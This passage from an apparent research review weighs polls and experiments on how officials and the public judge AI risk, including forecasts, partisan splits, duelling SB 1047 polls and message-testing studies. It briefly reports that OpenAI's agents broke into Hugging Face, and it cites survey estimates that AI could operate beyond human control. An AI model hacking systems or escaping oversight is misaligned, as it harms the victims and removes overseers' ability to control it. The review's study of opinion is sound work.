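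Of the security respondents, 63% expected AI resembling artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. LEAP's median expert gave a much later date, 2050, for AI that could do most office work. The gap may mean little, because the definitions differ and a change of wording moved the AI Impacts forecasts by about 70 years. Still, nothing here suggests that these officials expect slower progress than AI experts do.

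The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only one in four put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, even though that allows more time. Many respondents apparently think AI could escape human control without causing a catastrophe on that scale.

Two of the survey's headline findings sound more alarming than the answers behind them. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought it unlikely. The report also says that most respondents believe the risk of catastrophe already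 exceeds what they find acceptable. This is based on the 61% whose estimate was at or above their own limit, which would include someone who puts the risk at 5% and is willing to accept 5%.

In these surveys, the respondents' written comments come closest to Gates's claim. Respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress and adapts too slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Several said that colleagues were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier.

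However, the respondents made these comments when asked about the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, a question that presupposes a gap. They were also describing other people. Almost all (93%) had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and specialists in any field tend to think their colleagues should give it more attention. Finding out whether those colleagues really expect slower progress would require surveying them too.

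Not every respondent thought that the government takes AI too lightly. One complained that leaders had held back innovation by focusing too much on risk. Others wrote that companies exaggerate what their models can do, that the models fail badly in security work, and that officials without technical training can't tell hype from reality. An official who hears only the companies' claims could overestimate today's models and still underestimate those of 2028.

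The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and other participants' suggestions, so the sample probably overrepresents people who care about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead of online, which may have made them more careful about what they said. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the same people might give higher estimates now.

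On biological weapons, the security specialists seem more worried than people who build the technology. Among those who answered that section, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing such weapons. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that she usually finds less agreement among people who make biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Her comparison is an impression from conversations, and nobody has asked both groups the question.

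### Rules and party

US policymakers in both parties say they are concerned about AI, but they disagree about what government should do. Among the state legislators, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. 67% of the Democrats supported formal government regulation, but only 38% of the Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to favour more AI expertise and capacity in government, and they thought it much more important to listen to private companies.

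The parties may be further apart on the risks than they appear, because the sample was small. Jacobson and colleagues had answers from only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so they could easily have missed a true difference of 15 points.

In a survey of congressional aides reported in *HillFaith's HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state AI regulation, while 37% wanted federal rules only, the approach President Trump was pushing for. The share who wanted a combination was almost identical among Republican and Democratic aides. HillFaith gives neither the number of aides who answered nor the response rate. The question was about which level of government should regulate AI, not how strict the rules should be. Congress has about 12,000 aides with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides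 Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Their views may differ from those of the members they work for.

The national security respondents favoured firm limits on military AI. Nearly all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Smaller majorities supported bans on autonomous military action (70%), autonomous cyber operations (67%) and the use of lethal force without human authorisation (56%). They were much less confident that the limits would work in practice. About a quarter (26%) thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, and 48% said this depended entirely on how the system was set up.

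In public, members of Congress are more divided than these surveys suggest. A journalist at the news site NOTUS collected statements and bills on AI from as many members as possible and found that their positions now largely follow party lines. Democrats mostly want more safeguards, while Republicans mostly want the government not to intervene. The parties may have moved apart since the state legislators were surveyed in 2021 and 2022. Politicians may also answer an anonymous survey differently from how they speak in public, where party leaders, donors and voters can hear them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question members of Congress confidentially and compare their answers with their public statements.

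Lawmakers' public support for a campaign is similarly hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 British lawmakers back a call by the campaign group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. These lawmakers have endorsed a strong claim about AI risk, but they are a small minority of the two houses of Parliament. Those who haven't signed may disagree, may prefer not to sign campaign statements, or may not have seen the request.

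Official documents have the same weakness. *Regulating AI* (2026), which analysed reports by US state committees on AI, acknowledges that policymakers' personal views remain unknown without interviews, which officials are hard to recruit for. The states it covered had also chosen to set up these committees, so they were probably more interested in AI than other states.

Evidence on European Union officials is even more limited. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank, surveyed 327 people in its French-speaking network and 96 in its English-speaking one, but both groups included researchers, think-tank staff and people from NGOs as well as civil servants. There seems to be no published survey of members of the European Parliament alone.

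### What politicians think voters want

A politician's own view of AI risk may matter less than what she believes her voters think, and politicians often misjudge their voters' opinions. In 2012 and 2014, political scientists asked 3,765 US state legislators and legislative candidates to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues, then compared the estimates with what voters there thought. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more so than Democrats. One likely reason is that Republican voters had become especially likely to contact their legislators, who then assumed that the people they heard from were typical of the district. Researchers later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative public opinion was.

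Nobody appears to have tested whether legislators know what their constituents think about AI. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators for their own opinions, reusing many questions from an earlier study of public and expert opinion, so legislators' views can be compared with the public's. But they didn't ask legislators to estimate their constituents' views. A proper test would be to ask each legislator what share of her district wants, say, mandatory safety tests for AI models, and compare the answer with a poll of that district.

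Politicians could misjudge public opinion on AI in either direction. A politician who overestimates how conservative her district is might assume that voters dislike all regulation, including of AI. The people who contact her could mislead her in the same direction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found that respondents of high social and economic standing were less likely than others to put safety ahead of innovation. If such people write to politicians more often, their letters will make the public seem less worried about AI than it is. But people who fear AI also organise and write letters, and a legislator who receives many warnings about extinction may overestimate how much her voters worry about it.

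If politicians misjudge their voters on AI, telling them the truth might change what they do. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* describes an experiment with 534 state legislators, who vastly overestimated how hostile the other party's voters were and how much those voters supported undemocratic practices. Legislators randomly chosen to receive accurate figures became less supportive of such practices themselves. Opinions on AI might be easier to shift, because many legislators haven't made up their minds, or harder, because a legislator who learns that her voters want strict rules still has to decide which rules would work.

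## What the public says about AI risk, and how much it matters to them

Many polls have asked Americans about AI. Most Americans say they are worried about it and want the government to do more. Far fewer treat it as a leading political issue, and many have no settled opinion on any particular law.

### How concern has changed since 2021

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys capture opinion about AI at only one point in time, which makes changes hard to follow. One of the better series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked US adults since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 people answered.

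| | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned than excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

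Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Since then the overall figure has hardly moved, although AI has improved enormously. The question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. A flat figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the public stopped paying attention. It also doesn't show that concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

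The trend in public worry depends on the question asked and the starting year. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 2026 figure is well above the one for 2025 but almost the same as in 2023. Young people's views again changed most, with the share among adults under 30 rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

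Worry about jobs has grown more clearly. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found the steepest increase, with the share expecting fewer job opportunities rising from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, only slightly more than the 68% in 2023, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

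Americans' opinion of the pace of AI was also steady through most of 2026. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov found 65% at the end of May (YouGov, 2026) and 63% in July. In late September, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64%, with 27% calling the pace about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The share who thought the pace was too fast stayed within two points over those seven months, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies began to call for a slowdown during that time.

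These answers measure whether people are concerned about the pace of AI, not whether they are aware of it, and a person can have one without the other. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that she expected AI to keep progressing and that the speed didn't really bother her. She is as aware of AI's progress as Gates would want, though he might want her to be more worried.

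### Party, age and AI use

Between 2021 and 2024, a larger share of Republicans than Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Since then, Democrats have become the more worried party on several questions. In the September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The same month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

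But a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference between the parties, with 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats seeing at least some risk to society. These results are compatible because large majorities in both parties agree that AI is at least somewhat risky, but Democrats are much more likely to choose the strongest answer. A poll that combines "somewhat" and "very" will therefore show a smaller partisan gap than one that reports "very" alone.

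The switch between the parties may have more to do with the presidency than with AI. Republicans were more worried under Joe Biden, and Democrats are more worried under Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. If so, the gap could reverse again after the next election.

The best evidence on age and AI use comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July. Respondents said what effect they expected AI to have on various parts of life over the next ten years. The table shows the share who expected a negative effect. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

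| | All adults | Heavy users | Non-users | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US overall | 39% | 29% | 54% | 47% | 30% |
| Privacy and data security | 69% | 69% | 68% | 72% | 64% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 55% | 66% | 66% | 57% |
| Jobs | 58% | 57% | 58% | 69% | 50% |
| Accuracy of online news | 51% | 49% | 57% | 63% | 43% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 31% | 49% | 51% | 29% |

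Heavy users are far more positive than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy, so familiarity does not seem to relieve those two fears. Using AI may not be what makes heavy users more positive overall, because people who dislike it have a good reason to avoid it.

Young adults are the exception to any simple link between using AI and being optimistic about it. They use AI about as much as other adults, or more, but they are more pessimistic than people over 65 about everything in the table. They also have longer careers ahead of them.

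College graduates use AI more than people without degrees, but the two groups are similarly worried about losing work to it. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 50% of college graduates used AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees. Among all respondents, 53% feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, and Konduparty (2026) reports that people of different ages, sexes and education levels broadly shared this fear.

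Most of these polls are American, and Americans are unusually worried. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Gates speaks of most people and most of society, so American polls may overstate how worried that wider public is. They also can't show whether people elsewhere are calmer because they know less about AI, expect more benefit from it, or trust their governments to control it.

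### Which harms worry people

People worry most about familiar harms. In a YouGov survey from March 2026, 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). The question covered all technology, so some respondents may have been thinking of social media or nuclear weapons.

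In the same survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, almost the same share as in the public. This is only a rough check on Gates's picture of insiders and outsiders, because most of these people have probably never worked at an AI lab. But experience in the wider industry doesn't seem to make people more afraid of extinction.

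Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country's jobs than on their own. Large majorities expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but in September only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). A worker can consistently expect a third of jobs to go and their own to survive, but if nearly everyone expects this, some of them will be wrong.

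People often raise misuse when they choose the topic themselves. In the UK, 32% of people who answered open questions from YouGov's AI interviewer mentioned fraud, deepfakes or other harmful uses. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of people in the United States were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

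Estimates of how many people fear extinction depend heavily on the question:

- 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", according to the Quinnipiac poll.
- 61% believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).
- 36% were concerned in late 2024 that AI may cause the end of the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, which drew on a YouGov survey.
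- 27% of registered voters thought in mid-2026 that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.

Some of the spread must come from the polls' different dates, because YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction rose during 2025. But the wording probably matters more, because far more people will say they are somewhat concerned about a potential threat than will call extinction likely. Even 27% is a remarkable share for such an outcome, though some of those respondents may have meant extinction in thousands of years, or simply wanted to express dislike of AI. The 2023 poll at least shows that the fear was widespread long before Gates began his warnings.

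### Where AI ranks among other problems

Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, 28% of the 1,200 respondents named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). AI had no category of its own. The closest was "advancement of computers/technology", which less than 0.5% of respondents named in July and no more than 1% in any month that year. A few people who fear AI may have said "jobs" instead, but only 1% named unemployment.

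The share of Americans who appear to care about AI can be 73% or close to zero, depending on whether the pollster brings it up. But people can care about an issue without naming it in response to an open-ended question. Only 2% named education and 4% healthcare, though Americans are not indifferent to either. When Gallup asked in October how much particular issues mattered to people's votes in the midterm elections, healthcare was among the top three, along with the economy and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

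Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters used a less demanding test, asking for people's top two issues, and only 6% included AI. People who think AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a top issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction. The other 4% or so who chose AI came from the remaining 73% of voters, or about one in 18 of them. Rounding makes these figures imprecise.

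People who say AI is dangerous but leave it off their list of concerns may not really believe in the danger. A person who was sure that her house would burn down this year would not rank that below petrol prices. But they may also expect the danger to come decades from now, or think that politicians can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, also mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

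The parties also offer voters little choice on AI. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A voter who cares a lot about AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it will vote based on other issues.

Jain's explanation is that AI remains a theoretical danger to people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but how much this would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022.

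Data centres, the part of AI that people can see around them, offer some support for this view. The Annenberg researchers surveyed largely the same people in February–March and again in June–July. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while their views on AI's effect on the country and on whether the government regulates it too little barely changed. AI had already topped Penta Group's survey of policymakers and other opinion formers in Washington, so if ranking AI low means underestimating it, the public underestimates it more than policymakers do.

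### What people know about current AI

None of this tests Gates's claim about awareness. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. About half of adults use chatbots, roughly a quarter of them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

But people often misjudge their own knowledge, and using a chatbot to write emails teaches a person little about AI that runs experiments or breaks into computers. The Wisconsin survey is more useful because it asked about facts. It found that 74% of respondents knew an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definite, and 68% knew a system connected to the internet can still make things up. Fewer than half had heard people say AI can "hallucinate".

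These questions measure whether people know AI's weaknesses. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still think of AI as an unreliable search engine. Gates believes visible mistakes are one reason people underestimate AI, so knowing its weaknesses could make people underestimate it more.

The Bentley-Gallup survey comes closer to measuring beliefs about AI's ability. In 2023 and 2026, respondents judged whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. More people still chose "worse" than "better" for every repeated task. The share who chose "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people now think AI is as good as a human. The share who chose "better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

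These changes are small given how much the technology changed over those three years. They fit the earlier finding that people outside the field expect less of AI as a practical tool than experts do. But Gallup didn't compare the answers with test results, which would be hard for some of the tasks. For example, whether AI gives better financial advice than a person depends on which person it is compared with.

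In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Superforecasters, many experts and Gates himself had also underestimated its pace. None of these polls shows whether the public still underestimates it more than they do.

The link between knowledge of AI and fear of it is unclear. In the 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% overall. That seems to support Gates, but these people may have learned about AI because they were already worried, as may be true of the experts in Field's survey. The sample of 1,110 adults also probably included few who claimed to know a great deal.

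### The rival polls on SB 1047

If many people have given AI little thought, they may first hear of a law from a pollster's description, and that description can sway their answers, as the polls on California's SB 1047 show. The bill, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to prepare plans for preventing mass casualties or damage. Its supporters and opponents both commissioned polls of California voters, and each side found that voters agreed with it.

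David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) asked 800 likely voters in May about a bill on AI. Respondents heard that it would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could be used, for example, to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or risk action by the state's attorney general. The description included no argument against the bill, and 77% supported it. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, paid for the survey.

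The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, commissioned a poll of 1,005 likely voters in August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then read that the bill would create a new state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. Only 28% supported the bill, and 46% opposed it.

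The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill itself. The Chamber's description was misleading in at least one important way, because the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which few small startups could afford. Disagreement about what the bill said was not limited to the pollsters. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) notes that people called it everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian".

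The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for rules against catastrophic AI risks, ran several polls on SB 1047. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave arguments from both sides, including the worry that the bill would hurt small developers, and found 59% in favour in July. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* put support at 65% in August. After critics objected to the wording of such polls, AIPI wrote another with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. The new questionnaire described the required audits, the new state board and the possible damage to open-source AI, as well as the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

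| Poll (2024) | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | For only | 77% | not given |
| AIPI, July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, August | not given | 65% | 25% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The two sides' polls, taken less than three months apart, differed by 49 points on support for the bill. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the margins of error were between three and four points. A change in public opinion can't explain it either, since AIPI found majorities for the bill both before and after the Chamber's poll. The joint poll deserves the most trust because someone from each side had to accept its wording. It suggests that about 60% of California voters would have supported the bill after hearing a short summary of the arguments.

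However, most voters had not heard such a summary, so the figure measures a first reaction more than an opinion they already held. That reaction wasn't firm. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% of the same respondents thought their representatives should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no option to be unsure, 60% said "just right". Many of them probably picked the middle answer because they didn't know.

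Support also depended on how concrete the question was. In the same poll, 74% wanted safety measures to prevent dangerous capabilities, but only 53% wanted a new state office to check that developers complied. Most people support the aim of a safety law, but fewer support the agency, the cost or the penalties that would make it work.

This is why a large majority for "regulation" may be a poor guide to support for a particular law. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Suppose half of them would accept only a federal regulator and the other half only private auditors. A bill for either one would then have just 43% support. The Californian polls found this kind of disagreement. In the Chamber's poll, respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%, but in the joint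 poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

Legislators also have to consider whether their position on a bill will lose them votes. In AIPI's July poll, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported SB 1047 and 16% said less likely, but 47% said it would make no difference. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because respondents had just answered 12 questions about the bill.

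Still, the polls tell us something about what voters want. Support was more than twice as high as opposition in each of the AIPI polls, and even the Chamber's question, which mentioned fines and bureaucrats, did not produce a majority against the bill. Campaigners continue to use such polls. In June 2026, Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported wide majorities against a federal AI bill in the districts of two of its backers, one from each party. The backers probably wouldn't describe their bill as weakening AI laws, and a poll that used their description might well find a majority for it.

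## Experiments on whether information changes concern and support for rules

Gates's campaign is based on the assumption that learning how fast AI is moving makes people worry more, that this worry makes them want stricter rules, and that some of them then act, for example by signing a petition. Polls can't test this, because people who know a lot about AI differ from everyone else in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who reads a text, so any later difference between the readers and a control group must come from the text or from chance.

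### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Gates warns of lost jobs and of catastrophes in the same essay. Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either extinction risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups.

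The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Reading headlines about extinction did not make present harms seem less serious. The only real sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where these headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. The statistical significance of that drop was borderline after correction, and the ratings rose slightly in the larger third experiment. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whatever they had read.

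Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as about concern, but none of their three main measures (capability, likelihood and impact) measures how worried people are. Someone can read that AI might kill everyone and accept that it could without becoming more worried. The experiments also provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, points out that extinction warnings could still affect funding and regulators' attention. Regulators have a limited number of inspectors, so assigning them to one danger can leave fewer for another, even if the public can worry about both.

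### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

Gates's main complaint is that people don't know how fast AI is moving. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing what happens when someone tells them. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read one of three short texts. In each text, experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text.

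UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs. Together, the three texts raised worry but did not affect support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 text raised worry significantly on its own. The researchers think this may be because people found a distant date more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

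The study could have missed small effects. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each, and a difference of up to about six points between two groups on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance. The 2060 text may not really have worked better than the others, since one result can pass a significance test while a similar one narrowly fails.

The timing also matters, because in early 2024 few people had reason to believe that AI would be able to replace nurses within two years, and a date without supporting evidence didn't give them one. Gates himself changed his mind after seeing what Claude Code could do, not because of a date.

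### Warnings and views on policy

A larger experiment did find an effect on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three versions of a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation by a fictional politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both. The table shows how each group differed, in percentage points, from a control group that read no statement.

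| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition on AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%. This is the best experimental support for Gates's assumption. However, the statement combined a warning with a promise of help, and the experiment can't separate their effects. People may have wanted intervention because a politician had just offered it.

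The effect was also less clear for particular policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. The tax on robots, which Gates also proposes, was an exception, as readers of the pessimistic statement supported it more than readers of the optimistic one did.

None of the statements made people more willing to act. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did when they could click through to Change.org at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

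People who worry about AI may still not support rules if they doubt the rules would work. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans on messages about extinction risk, fear raised people's sense of danger, but their support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether the message convinced them that regulation would work.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, but they were also less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. Readers who doubt such tests may see little point in the safety evaluations that Gates wants.

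The first of these changes is more certain than the second. The researchers asked the same question about society before and after the reading, and the data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. For testing, the ratio was only 37, and the questions differed before and after, which may explain some of the change. The readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed about the same. More surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles made them more afraid of losing control of AI.

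### Wording, victims and messengers

Most of Hou and colleagues' participants (718 people) read neutral explanations of AI instead. Some of these texts described AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think", while others covered the same facts without such language. The human terms had little or no effect on people's opinions, so a text's content seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human, at least in a single sitting.

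Stories about particular people may raise concern about AI more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories with an identifiable victim increased it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Such stories are easier to write about harms that have already happened than about extinction, because past harms have real victims to describe.

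Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. Because they were looking for ways to mobilize people, an independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the results.

The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) concludes that the most persuasive story starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and only then turns to catastrophe. This order appealed to both conservatives and liberals. But focus groups have no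 control group, so they can't show how much news of the break-in added or whether people would have reacted differently to another order.

There is less evidence on who should deliver the warning. Hoes and Gilardi's texts resembled newspaper articles, Menon and Zhang's cited unnamed experts, and Battiston and colleagues invented a politician, but none of these studies attributed the same text to different messengers. Researchers could test this by showing the same warning under Gates's name, an AI scientist's, a union leader's or no name. They would need enough Republicans and Democrats to analyse each party separately, because a messenger who persuades one party may put off the other.

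Menon and Zhang didn't test the effect of expert consensus either, because their texts didn't include how many experts agreed. Researchers could honestly tell participants that more than three-quarters of the experts in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but not that experts agree on the chance of extinction, since their views on that differ widely.

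### Safety against innovation, cost and China

Most of these experiments let people support a policy without giving anything up, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence* made participants weigh trade-offs. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

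People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first (about 56% against 44%). Each of the other two features made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Americans preferred government to company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

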